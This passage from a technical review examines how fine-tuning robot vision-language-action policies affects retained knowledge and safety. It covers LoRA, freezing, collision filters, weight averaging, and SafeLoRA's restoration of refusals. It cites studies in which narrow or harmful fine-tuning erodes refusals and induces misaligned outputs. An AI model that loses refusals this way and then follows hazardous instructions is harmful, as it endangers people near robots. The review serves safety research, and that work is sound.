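VLM2VLA kept at least 85% of Gemma's score on each of the twelve benchmarks. Hancock and colleagues trained a second policy in the same way, except that it wrote each digit as one of the ten tokens Gemma was least likely to produce. That policy scored about as well overall and beat VLM2VLA on five benchmarks, so the rewriting into text wasn't what preserved Gemma's knowledge. Hancock and colleagues therefore attribute most of the preservation to LoRA, but they did not fully fine-tune Gemma on the same data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of LoRA from those of the model, the dataset and the learning rate.

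OpenVLA also forgot less than its scores of zero suggest. A model that guessed on a multiple-choice test would score above zero, so OpenVLA had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. It usually chose the right colour when Kachaev and colleagues let it answer by moving a cube.

### What the retained knowledge did for the robot

Hancock and colleagues ran more than 800 trials on a WidowX arm in a toy kitchen, with 30 trials per policy for most tasks. OpenVLA, which had trained on far more robot data, did best at picking up a carrot and at putting it on a plate, though VLM2VLA's success rates on these familiar tasks were comparable. VLM2VLA did better than OpenVLA and ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning, when the task had two parts or the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi.

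In the hardest task, the robot had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from its robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of trials, while OpenVLA and ECoT had little or no success. The policy that used rare tokens for digits succeeded in 30%, although it had done about as well as VLM2VLA on the question-answering tests. The exact gap is uncertain because each policy had only 30 trials, with 18 successes against 9. Still, the result fits the pattern in which a backbone retains knowledge that the robot's actions don't reflect.

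VLM2VLA gives up speed and precision in return. It took a median of 6.1 seconds, and up to 48.8 seconds, to write one motion plan and chunk on a data-centre graphics processor. These times exclude the call to Gemini, which checks after each chunk whether the subtask is complete. The policy can move the gripper in three directions but cannot rotate it, so it can't do tasks such as pouring. It would also react too slowly to a person who reached into its workspace.

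None of the trials tested safety behaviour. To protect the equipment, Hancock and colleagues ran every policy with an external filter that blocked movements into the counter or wall, so the trials could not measure how well the policies avoided such collisions on their own.

VLM2VLA would still be an unusually good candidate for a safety test. Its starting model can decline a request in words, and the policy still produces text, so researchers could check directly whether it still refuses after robot training. They would also have to change the control software, because it retries when the output has the wrong format and would probably treat a written refusal in place of a list of movements as an error.

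### The learning-rate objection

A method can appear to forget less because it was trained at a lower learning rate. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and a lower rate usually means less learning and less forgetting. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether LoRA still forgets less when full fine-tuning can also use a lower rate.

They trained two text models, GPT-2-small and Llama 2 7B, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning at a range of learning rates, and saved versions of each model during training. For GPT-2, they measured forgetting as the rise in error on ordinary web text and learning as the fall in error on a new task, such as mathematics or coding. For every LoRA version of GPT-2, they found a fully fine-tuned version that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also gave a better trade-off between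 learning and forgetting for Llama 2, which they trained on mathematics.

Earlier work concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Liu, Wang and Zhang got the same result when they ran each method only at the learning rate that gave its best score on the new task. Full fine-tuning forgot more in that comparison because its learning rate was chosen without regard to forgetting. Forgetting also depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into weight updates, and was lowest when fine-tuning used the same one as the original training.

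The objection applies to VLM2VLA, which was not compared with a fully fine-tuned version at any learning rate. Using LoRA for much of π0 also did not prevent heavy forgetting when the policy learned a series of tasks without replay. But Liu, Wang and Zhang worked only with text and did not measure safety, so their result doesn't show that gentle full fine-tuning would preserve a robot's refusals.

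An integrator should therefore treat the learning rate as part of the safety decision. A sensible procedure would be to train at several rates, save versions along the way, discard those that perform the new task poorly, and choose among the rest by how they behave in hazardous scenes. This requires many trials on a physical robot. Five learning rates with four saved versions each, at 50 trials per version, would take 1,000 trials, more than Hancock and colleagues ran in their whole study. LoRA's lower memory needs may still make it the practical choice, but a policy fine-tuned with LoRA still needs these tests.

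Stopping training early is no substitute either. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on harmless tasks. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. An integrator who stopped early to protect old skills could therefore end up with one of the less safe versions.

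### Rank and harmful training data

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) varied the LoRA rank while training Gemma3-4B, a smaller relative of VLM2VLA's starting model. Gemma3-4B gave text answers to questions about images and did not control a robot. They trained it on 1,500 examples whose answers drew racist conclusions from photographs of faces. Then they asked it unrelated questions and sampled three answers to each. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning harmful or otherwise objectionable content, and they kept the worst score for each question.

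On 250 questions about ordinary images, the average score was 1.37 before training, 39.12 after training at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. The rank-8 figure may be a copying error, because the paper gives the same score and margin of error for a rank-128 model trained on data that was only 10% harmful. On text-only questions, the score also rose between rank 8 and rank 128, from 1.19 to 41.19.

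These scores mostly reflect how much harmful behaviour the model learned and generalised, rather than how much good behaviour it forgot. Every rank had the same learning rate, and the additional trainable parameters at higher ranks can produce a larger total change in the same number of steps. Adjusting the learning rate for each rank might reduce the difference. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that higher ranks generally gave a better balance of learning and forgetting, which is compatible with this result if a higher rank mainly helps the model learn whatever is in the data. An integrator whose demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour therefore can't assume that a lower rank is safer. An integrator who doubts the quality of the data has a reason to prefer a low rank, but should not rely on it.

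The text-only score at rank 8 was slightly below the untrained model's score on images, so a text-only test would have missed the problem. An integrator who checks whether a policy's backbone still refuses dangerous requests should include camera images in the test.

### SafeLoRA: projecting the update

SafeLoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, tries to undo damage after LoRA training has finished. It compares an aligned model, which has had safety training, with an unaligned model of the same design. For each layer, the difference between their weights serves as an estimate of what the safety training changed:

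$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying the LoRA update $\Delta W = s\,BA$ by $C$ emphasises the directions that safety training changed most and suppresses the others. Hsu and colleagues call this a projection, although $C$ is a faster approximation to a true one. They make the replacement only in layers where it would alter the update's direction substantially:

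$$\Delta W \leftarrow C\,\Delta W \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\,\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\,\Delta W\rVert_F} < \tau$$

The fraction measures the similarity between the original and projected updates and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. With a higher threshold $\tau$, more layers change. The method needs no safety data or further training.

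The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. The quality score is out of 10 for the harmful examples and Alpaca. For the other two datasets, it is a percentage that measures overlap with reference summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful requests not refused, LoRA | Harmful requests not refused, SafeLoRA | Quality, LoRA | Quality, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 3.03% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
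| Alpaca | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Dialogue summaries | 9.70% | 3.94% | 49.57% | 50.96% |
| Dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66% | 49.79% |

The first result is the least informative, though it looks the most impressive. The original model also failed to refuse 3.03% of harmful requests and scored 6.31 for quality, so discarding the whole update would have worked just as well. The summaries are a better test because the model scored only 34% for quality before fine-tuning and so had something to learn. SafeLoRA kept nearly all of the improvement while restoring most of the refusals.

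A later retest by Vishnubhotla and colleagues was less favourable. On two Llama models, SafeLoRA could reduce harmful responses but usually lowered accuracy on the new task. For the 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on school mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful responses from 6.93% to 2.50% but also lowered accuracy from 68.46% to 49.73%. A version chosen for accuracy reached 67.78% accuracy, with 3.18% harmful responses. Results on two Qwen models were mixed, and in one case SafeLoRA made both accuracy and safety worse.

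### The missing pair of checkpoints

SafeLoRA needs an aligned and an unaligned checkpoint (a saved set of weights) with matching layers. Developers of open language models often release both, as a chat model and the version before chat training. The aligned checkpoint also has to be good enough. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), SafeLoRA performed poorly with Mistral-7B-Instruct in that role, so the comparison used Zephyr-7B instead. *CSULoRA* (2026) replaces the projection with a gentler correction but needs the same kind of pair.

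A robot policy's developer may release only one checkpoint, and many policies have had no safety training that comparing two checkpoints could isolate. The chat model used as the policy's backbone and that model's predecessor could only partly replace the missing pair, because the difference between them reflects training in conversation as well as refusal and does not cover an action head, which neither model has. VLM2VLA would be the easiest policy to try, because it has no separate action head and its LoRA matrices are applied directly to a chat model. Even there, preserving refusals in text might not stop the arm from carrying out a harmful instruction.

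An integrator could also make the pair of aligned and unaligned models that SafeLoRA requires. Hsu and colleagues got similar results when they created the unaligned model by fine-tuning the aligned one on a few harmful examples. HazardArena's two copies of π0, one trained with refusals and one without, are close to what the method requires, but the difference between them would also include chance variation between training runs. No published study appears to have tested SafeLoRA on a robot policy.

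## Freezing the backbone or the whole policy

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged but adds changes on top of them. Freezing part of a policy adds nothing to that part, so it computes exactly what it did before. The experiments on freezing measured retained knowledge, instruction following, or how often a robot hit an obstacle. None tested whether a policy that used to decline hazardous instructions still did so after fine-tuning.

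### What each form of freezing leaves open

Freezing only the vision encoder, as Yin and colleagues did in *RoboShackles*, fixes the features that the policy extracts from a camera image. A feature that distinguishes a knife from a spoon will survive, but the language model and the action head can learn a new response to it. Freezing the whole backbone, as in *ScaleVLA*, also fixes how the policy combines the image with the instruction and leaves only the action head to train.

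Knowledge insulation is often mistaken for a frozen backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) starts from the observation that a backbone gets worse at interpreting commands when it learns from the errors of an action expert that outputs continuous values. The remedy is to block that signal and give the backbone a different one. In simplified notation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_b,\theta_a) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}(\theta_b) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}\big(\theta_a,\; \mathrm{sg}[f_{\theta_b}(o,\ell)]\big)$$

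where $\theta_b$ is the backbone's weights, $\theta_a$ the action expert's, and $f_{\theta_b}(o,\ell)$ the backbone's internal activations for an observation and an instruction. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, short for stop-gradient, makes training treat those activations as constants. The second term therefore adjusts only the action expert. The backbone learns from the first term, in which it predicts the same motions divided into bins and written as tokens, as *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* describes.

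| Form | Weights that change | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen vision encoder | Language model and action head | How the policy interprets the scene and the instruction, and how it moves |
| Frozen backbone | Action head | How the policy turns the backbone's activations into motion, including whether it moves at all |
| Knowledge insulation | Backbone and action expert, each from its own loss | Potentially everything, though the action expert's errors cannot alter the backbone |
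| Frozen policy with a separate module | The module | The motion that the robot carries out, but not what the policy proposes for a given observation |

On a table-clearing task, π0 struggled to follow instructions, while the insulated policy followed them well. Blocking the signal also gave better results than joint training without the block or extra image-and-text data. Following instructions is a skill, and a policy that gets better at it may also follow harmful instructions more faithfully.

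Integrators can lose the insulation when they simplify the training, as happened in *HiFi-UMI*. Insulation without its token loss amounts to freezing the backbone. Flow matching was the only loss in that run, so blocking its gradients from the backbone would have left the backbone with no training signal.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the action head alone

*How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of fine-tuning the same policy: training every weight, using LoRA, and training only the action expert. Its test of retained knowledge, GrinningFace, requires the robot to pick up a cube and put it on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction describes. Emojis are common on the web but rare in robot recordings, so a policy that recognises one absent from the fine-tuning data almost certainly learned it from the backbone's original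 training.

The policy follows the design of π0, with PaliGemma as its backbone. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on about 913,000 robot recordings and then fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations featuring 100 emojis. They kept another 100 emojis for testing. They split the result into two factors:

$$\text{overall success} = \text{execution success} \times \text{recognition success}$$

Execution succeeds if the cube lands on any card, and recognition is the share of those placements on the correct one. With every weight trained, the averages over five rounds of 100 trials were:

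| Emojis in the test | Execution | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations seen in fine-tuning | 91.0% | 79.2% |
| Emojis seen in fine-tuning, combined at random | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| Emojis kept for testing | 93.6% | 45.2% |

Choosing at random would score about 33% on the three-way recognition test. If the policy recognized some of the test emojis and chose at random for the rest, its score of 45.2% implies that it recognized about 18% of them. Before any robot training, the backbone alone scored 89% on a similar test, which implies about 84% by the same reasoning.

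LoRA and training only the action expert both raised recognition, but Zhang and colleagues describe the gains as slight. Training only the action expert also fitted the data poorly, even on familiar scenes. In the introduction, they attribute this to inadequate learning of the movements, but in the results section they report high execution success for all three methods, so the main weakness seems to be in choosing the right card.

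Fully freezing the backbone helped little, even though fine-tuning could not have damaged it. Most of the damage had probably happened earlier, during training on the 913,000 recordings. An integrator who freezes the backbone can't recover knowledge that the developer's training has already removed. When Zhang and colleagues used LoRA for that earlier stage as well as for fine-tuning, recognition rose above 90%. They got a similar result by skipping the robot recordings and applying LoRA directly to the original backbone. Both versions needed about 20,000 fine-tuning steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the ordinary policy.

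A smaller experiment, in which a physical robot arm only had to touch the card with the right emoji, gave a similar result. The ordinary policy chose correctly in 11 of 30 trials, and a version labelled "Freezing VLM" did so in 20 of the 28 trials in which it touched a card. The label is misleading for anyone deciding what to freeze, because this version was fine-tuned directly from the original backbone, without the earlier robot training.

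Training on actions divided into bins did not help by itself, with 10 correct choices out of 30. This suggests that binning alone does not protect the backbone, though it does not test knowledge insulation, which also blocks the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. Adding questions about emojis to the earlier training gave 26 correct choices out of 30. In simulation, those questions helped only when the images showed emojis printed on cards in the robot's own tabletop scene, and plain emoji images made no difference. If hazard knowledge behaves similarly, questions about stock photographs of knives would do little to help a robot.

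### How an action head can ignore a frozen backbone

Suppose the backbone passes two numbers to the action head. The first, $m$, is 1 when the instruction calls for movement, and the second, $z$, is 1 when the scene is hazardous. The head sets the arm's speed to

$$a = w\,m + v\,z$$

In the base policy, $w = 1$ and $v = -1$, so the arm moves at speed 1 in a safe scene and stays still in a hazardous one. The integrator's robot needs a command of 2 to make the same movement. All the demonstrations show permitted tasks, so $z$ is always 0, and training raises $w$ to 2 but leaves $v$ unchanged. In a hazardous scene the command is now $2 - 1 = 1$, and the arm moves towards the hazard at half speed, even though the backbone still detects the hazard perfectly and $v$ is the same as before.

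Real action heads are far more complicated, and the result could be better or worse than this. If the new robot has a different number of joints, the integrator may have to replace the head's output layer and lose any restraint that layer contained. Training outside the backbone can erase behaviour. GR00T N1.5 lost much of its performance on earlier tasks when it was trained without replay, even though its backbone stayed frozen.

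High task success also doesn't show that the head makes much use of the backbone. *Drop-Then-Recovery* reports that OpenVLA-OFT scored 95.0% on LIBERO with its full language model and 98.3% with half of the language model's blocks removed and the same amount of fine-tuning. Keeping only two blocks was enough to match the original score. These figures measure only skill, but they mean that a policy can pass the usual tests while barely using the part of the network where knowledge about hazards would be.

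Wang and colleagues, however, found that most of a skill survived when they subtracted it from the action head alone, so in that policy the backbone largely determined which task the robot performed. Freezing the backbone might therefore preserve a refusal better in that policy than in one with a large action expert. No published study appears to have tested this by fine-tuning only the action head of a policy that reliably refuses.

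### A filter around a frozen policy

If the whole policy is frozen, it will respond to the same observation and random noise with the same motion or refusal as before. It also can't learn a new task, so freezing it suits an integrator only if the policy already works on their robot. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) met this condition in the physical tests for *VLSA* by using the same hardware set-up that had produced the training recordings for their version of π0.5.

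Their method, AEGIS, trains nothing. A general vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the obstacle most likely to be in the way. Depth cameras locate it, and the software wraps one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's gripper. The filter then looks for the command closest to the policy's own that keeps the two apart:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\; \lVert u - u_{\text{vla}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -10\,h$$

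Here $u_{\text{vla}}$ is the policy's command, $h$ is the gap between the ellipsoids and $\dot{h}$ is how fast the gap is changing. At a gap of 5 centimetres, the gripper may approach at no more than 50 centimetres per second. At 1 centimetre the limit is 10 centimetres per second, and at zero it may not approach at all. Engineers call a function used this way a control barrier function.

On simulated LIBERO tasks with added obstacles, the filter raised the share of trials without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success, which here includes trials with collisions, rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked things over and then couldn't finish. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to mistakes in locating the obstacle and to the rest of the arm, which the filter does not guard.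 They also saw the robot avoid an obstacle and then fail the task because the detour had put the arm in a position that was rare in the policy's training data.

### VLA-Stem: training a module and leaving the policy alone

In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small trained network, Stem, that decides every movement. The frozen π0.5 proposes a chunk of eight actions, which software converts into a path for the gripper. At each of the next eight steps, Stem receives that path, the robot's joint positions, and the position and size of up to three obstacles, and outputs the command that the arm executes. Stem can therefore react to a moving obstacle mid-chunk, when π0.5 takes in no new images. It has about 4.6 million parameters and receives neither camera images nor the instruction.

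Zou and colleagues trained Stem by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and learns to collect more reward. The reward at each step is

$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{task}} - w_2\, c + w_3\, e^{-7d} + w_4\, r_{\text{progress}}$$

The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ gives 0.4 for the first grasp and 1 for finishing. The collision term $c$ is 1 at any step with a collision or a breach of a spatial limit, and 0 otherwise. The term $d$ is the gripper's distance from the proposed path, with an allowance for its angle, and $r_{\text{progress}}$ rewards advancing along the path. In the last stage of training, the weights are $w_1 = 1.2$, $w_2 = 1$, $w_3 = 0.6$ and $w_4 = 0$. If distances are in metres, a detour of 10 centimetres at the correct angle reduces the path reward from 0.6 to about 0.3 per step, a smaller loss than the 1 per step subtracted for a collision.

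The distance is measured to the nearest part of the path still ahead, not to where the gripper should be at that moment, so Stem can wait for an obstacle to pass without a growing penalty. When Zou and colleagues instead scored each action against the policy's action for the same step, average success on a task of putting household objects in a container fell from 63% to 30%. Training began without obstacles, then added fixed ones and finally moving ones. Stem first learned with help from a teacher network that was also given the target object's location. Each full training run took about 82 million simulated steps.

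For comparison, Zou and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the policy on obstacle-avoidance demonstrations generated by a motion planner. They also put a version of the AEGIS filter around the frozen policy. The table gives the share of trials completed without a collision, then the share with a collision. Each pair of figures comes from 3,200 simulated trials.

| Task and obstacles | Frozen π0.5 alone | Fine-tuned on avoidance | Frozen π0.5 with filter | Frozen π0.5 with Stem |
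|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube, fixed | 3.3% / 87.8% | 28.5% / 44.1% | 16.2% / 23.0% | 52.2% / 23.2% |
| Picking up a cube, moving | 1.3% / 93.3% | 18.7% / 51.6% | 9.6% / 28.5% | 41.5% / 31.2% |
| Stowing objects, fixed | 0.0% / 59.0% | 0.7% / 21.6% | 35.0% / 26.1% | 57.8% / 17.6% |
| Stowing objects, moving | 2.6% / 61.6% | 47.8% / 23.3% | 16.8% / 26.6% | 59.5% / 12.0% |
| Stacking cubes, fixed | 17.3% / 73.2% | 0.6% / 74.7% | 23.7% / 45.1% | 51.4% / 33.5% |
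| Stacking cubes, moving | 12.5% / 70.1% | 6.4% / 60.7% | 40.8% / 22.4% | 54.2% / 7.8% |
| Average | 6.1% / 74.2% | 17.1% / 46.0% | 23.7% / 28.6% | 52.8% / 20.9% |

Fine-tuning on avoidance reduced collisions on average but left the robot worse at stacking than the untouched policy. The fine-tuned robot also often failed to pick up irregular objects such as a carrot, which the original policy usually managed. Zou and colleagues give no count of these grasping failures, but the stowing results with fixed obstacles are consistent with them. The fine-tuned policy neither finished nor collided in 77.7% of those trials, compared with 41.0% for the frozen policy and 24.6% with Stem. Collisions there probably fell partly because the robot failed before it could hit anything. More data did not solve the problem, since results peaked at 1,500 demonstrations and declined at 2,000.

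Stem did not reduce skill when there were no obstacles. Its success rate was 73.3% against 71.7% for picking up the cube, 70.6% against 61.4% for stowing, and 75.2% against 74.5% for stacking.

The comparison favours Stem in that the simulator gives it the exact position of every obstacle, whereas an ordinary VLA policy has to infer positions from images. The filter had the same information as Stem and still completed less than half as many trials, so exact positions don't explain all of Stem's advantage. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap between Stem and fine-tuning comes from leaving the policy frozen.

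Zou and colleagues froze π0.5 only after fine-tuning it on 100 demonstrations of each task. That fine-tuning could have removed any refusal behavior the released policy had, and Stem does nothing to prevent this.

On a physical arm, with 15 trials per task and setting, Stem cut the collision rate from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised the success rate from 0–20% to 47–60%. An extra camera located the obstacles by reading printed markers on them, so this method would not locate an unmarked obstacle such as a person's hand. A collision in at least one trial in five would also be unacceptable near people.

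### Preparing a policy for a filter's corrections

Hu and colleagues observed that a filter can prevent a collision but leave the policy stuck. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the policy's training data. It fine-tunes its policies instead of freezing them, and uses a filter built on AEGIS for protection.

The experiments used a Franka Panda arm for two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path in every trial. Each policy learned from 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 of one of three kinds: more ordinary demonstrations, varied paths with no obstacle, or several ways around an actual obstacle. The table gives the share of 20 trials in which the robot finished the task without a collision.

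| Policy and task | Ordinary data, no filter | Ordinary data, filter | Varied paths, filter | Avoidance paths, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the policies trained on ordinary data collided in every trial. With it, no policy collided, but π0.5 almost never finished its task. Without the filter, π0.5 had completed the drawer task in 45% of trials, counting trials with collisions. Hu and colleagues' filter, by contrast, raised task success. The results probably differ because here the robot could often finish despite a collision, and avoiding one always required a detour.

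Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of varied data in terms of the states the robot visits. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the added ones, and $p_S$ the distribution the robot meets when a filter is correcting it. If a fraction $\beta$ of the data is new, the distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between the training data and the filtered states satisfies

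$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\beta)p_0 + \beta p_\nu,\; p_S\big) \le (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_S) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_S)$$

If the added demonstrations are closer than the ordinary ones to what the robot will encounter, mixing them in brings the training data closer too. This result is correct but nearly restates its assumption, and Huang and colleagues did not measure these distances. Their experiments are better evidence. With the amount of data held constant, success rose as the demonstrations included more ways around the obstacle. On the sponge task, the success rate was still 50% to 60% with 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, compared with 5% for ordinary data.

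An integrator might not need varied demonstrations of every task. When π0.5 was trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, it safely closed the drawer in 65% of trials, compared with 5% when trained on ordinary data alone.

Huang and colleagues also removed the filter to see whether the policy had learned to avoid obstacles by itself. On the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of trials after training on varied paths and 65% after training on avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, the rates fell to 50% and 35%. This is weak evidence of a safety disposition. The policy with the higher rates had never had an obstacle in its way during the added demonstrations, so it may have avoided collisions simply because it had learned to take curved routes. With 20 trials per figure, the difference between the two policies could also be due to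 chance.

### Hazards that geometry does not reveal

AEGIS, Stem and the filter in *Intervention-Robust VLA* all protect against collisions. None limits how hard the robot presses on an object it is supposed to touch, and Zou and colleagues leave contact and force safety to future work. All three also depend on someone or something deciding which objects count as obstacles.

An instruction may be hazardous even if following it causes no collision. In HazardArena's power bank scenes, the paths to the tray and to the cooktop can both be clear, so a module that receives only positions and sizes has no basis for stopping one motion and allowing the other. If a baby counts as an obstacle, the robot may keep its distance when told to hand the baby a knife, but it would also be unable to hand over a toy. The vision-language model in AEGIS uses the instruction only to identify what might block the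 arm.

Stem could make a hazardous task more likely to succeed, because it learned to carry out whatever path the policy proposes. Zou and colleagues shifted one proposed chunk sideways or upwards by 15 to 20 centimetres, and the arm ended up closer to the altered path than to the original in 88 of 90 trials. If a frozen policy started moving a fork towards a power outlet, Stem would probably help it get there without bumping into anything. If the policy refused by staying still, Stem would receive a path with no movement, and no experiment has shown whether it would hold the arm in place.

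## Keeping weights close to the base policy: RETAIN and MAPS

Freezing fixes some weights and lets the rest move any distance, while regularization toward the base policy lets every weight move but keeps the whole policy near its starting point. The robot experiments with regularization measured retained skills and, in one case, retained vision-language knowledge, but none tested a safety disposition.

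### Three ways to stay close

The simplest penalty adds the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes each step away from the base policy more expensive. Some methods set a maximum distance instead and shrink the total change whenever an update goes beyond it. If the weights have moved a distance of 5 and the limit is 2, training multiplies the change by 0.4. The formula treats all weights alike, so a small change to a weight that a refusal depends on costs no more than an equal change to an unimportant one. (Elastic weight consolidation, a variant, charges more for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks.)

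A second penalty compares what the two policies do:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{o,\ell}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o,\ell)\,\big\Vert\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid o,\ell)\big)\Big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both policies assign the same probabilities to every action and grows as their probabilities become more different. The weights may change freely as long as the actions stay similar. But the penalty compares the policies only on the observations $o$ and instructions $\ell$ that the integrator supplies. If these all come from permitted tasks, it does not directly measure how the policy would respond to a hazardous one.

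Policies that generate actions from noise don't supply these probabilities directly. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) approximates the divergence by giving both policies the same 16 noise samples and comparing the mean and spread of the directions each predicts.

The third approach leaves training alone and averages the weights afterwards:

$$\tilde\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + a\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

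Here $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ stands for the fine-tuned weights and $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two weights are 1 and −1 in the base policy, and 2 and −0.5 after fine-tuning. With $a = 0.5$, the merged weights are 1.5 and −0.75. With $a = 0.9$, they are 1.9 and −0.55, close to the fine-tuned weights. Averaging the weights of a large network does not average its actions, so the merged policy must be tested to find out what it does.

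### How RETAIN chooses the mixture

Yadav and colleagues call their averaging method RETAIN. On a Franka arm in the standard DROID set-up, they started from π0-FAST-DROID, a released policy that outputs actions as tokens. In LIBERO, they started from their π0 policy trained on 117 tasks and fine-tuned it on three new ones, such as putting a pot on a stove, using about 45 demonstrations of each.

They tested each new task in scenes like those in the demonstrations and in three kinds of unfamiliar scene, with changes such as new objects, backgrounds or camera positions. They used one unfamiliar scene for validation, choosing the value of $a$ that worked best there and using it unchanged in the other two. They tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on the physical arm, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 in LIBERO.

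They also applied RETAIN after co-fine-tuning, a form of replay in which part of the training data came from the base policy's original dataset. The share was 20% on the physical arm and 50% in LIBERO. The table gives the values of $a$ they chose.

| New task | $a$ after ordinary fine-tuning | $a$ after co-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard (physical arm) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Putting plates in a rack (physical arm) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
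| Items into a basket (LIBERO) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mugs on plates (LIBERO) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Pot on a stove (LIBERO) | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The best mixtures in LIBERO were much closer to the fine-tuned policy than those on the physical arm. When the weights were too close to the base policy, success on the new LIBERO tasks was near zero.

### What RETAIN preserved

On the physical arm, the existing methods (full fine-tuning, LoRA, co-fine-tuning, and freezing the language model while training the rest) scored 70% to 80% in familiar scenes but averaged 30% to 50% in unfamiliar ones. RETAIN scored more than 60% in the unfamiliar plate scenes and close to 80% in the unfamiliar whiteboard scenes, about the same as in the familiar whiteboard scene. LoRA and co-fine-tuning did slightly worse than the other methods in the familiar whiteboard scene, perhaps because they restricted learning too much.

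These percentages include partial credit, so they are not the share of trials in which the robot finished the task. Yadav and colleagues gave, for example, 0.2 for picking up the eraser and 0.8 for making the wiping motion without removing enough of the text. They observed that ordinary fine-tuned policies tended either to complete the task or to fail entirely, while RETAIN policies usually got at least part of the way. RETAIN's lead in completed tasks may therefore be smaller than its lead in score, and each evaluation had only ten trials.

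RETAIN also did about as well as the base policy on other tasks, and did best when applied after co-fine-tuning. On the physical arm, this test had 44 trials across 17 instructions, with two or four trials each. Two of the instructions, putting a plate in a dish rack and cleaning a whiteboard, were nearly the same as the new tasks. The test could reveal a general collapse but could easily miss the loss of one skill.

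In LIBERO, some of the existing methods were almost perfect in familiar scenes. RETAIN still helped in unfamiliar ones, but by less than on the physical arm. Yadav and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the weaker base policy, which had learned from 5,300 demonstrations in 117 scenes, whereas π0-FAST-DROID had learned from 76,000 in 564 scenes and from further data from its developer. They support this explanation with a separate experiment, which repeated the plate task with three base policies trained on increasing amounts of robot data. Averaging helped more in unfamiliar scenes when the base policy had been trained on more data.

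Lowering the learning rate was not an adequate substitute for averaging the weights. Yadav and colleagues tried four rates on the mug task, and the lower ones preserved more of the old skills. But those skills still declined gradually, and success in unfamiliar scenes was worse than at the original rate. Stopping training early also differs from averaging. The weights followed a curved path during fine-tuning, so the straight line between the first and last weights, where the averages lie, passes through policies that training never produced.

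Yadav and colleagues don't fully understand why those in-between policies work well. They suspect the policies share a property found in earlier work on image and language models, where two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point often have a path between them along which error stays low. Even if task error stays low along the whole path, the policy's response to a dangerous instruction could change somewhere on it.

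### Which parts need averaging

RETAIN can also use a separate coefficient for each part of the policy:

$$\tilde\theta_i = (1-a_i)\,\theta_{\text{base},i} + a_i\,\theta_{\text{ft},i}, \qquad i \in \{\text{vision},\ \text{language},\ \text{action}\}$$

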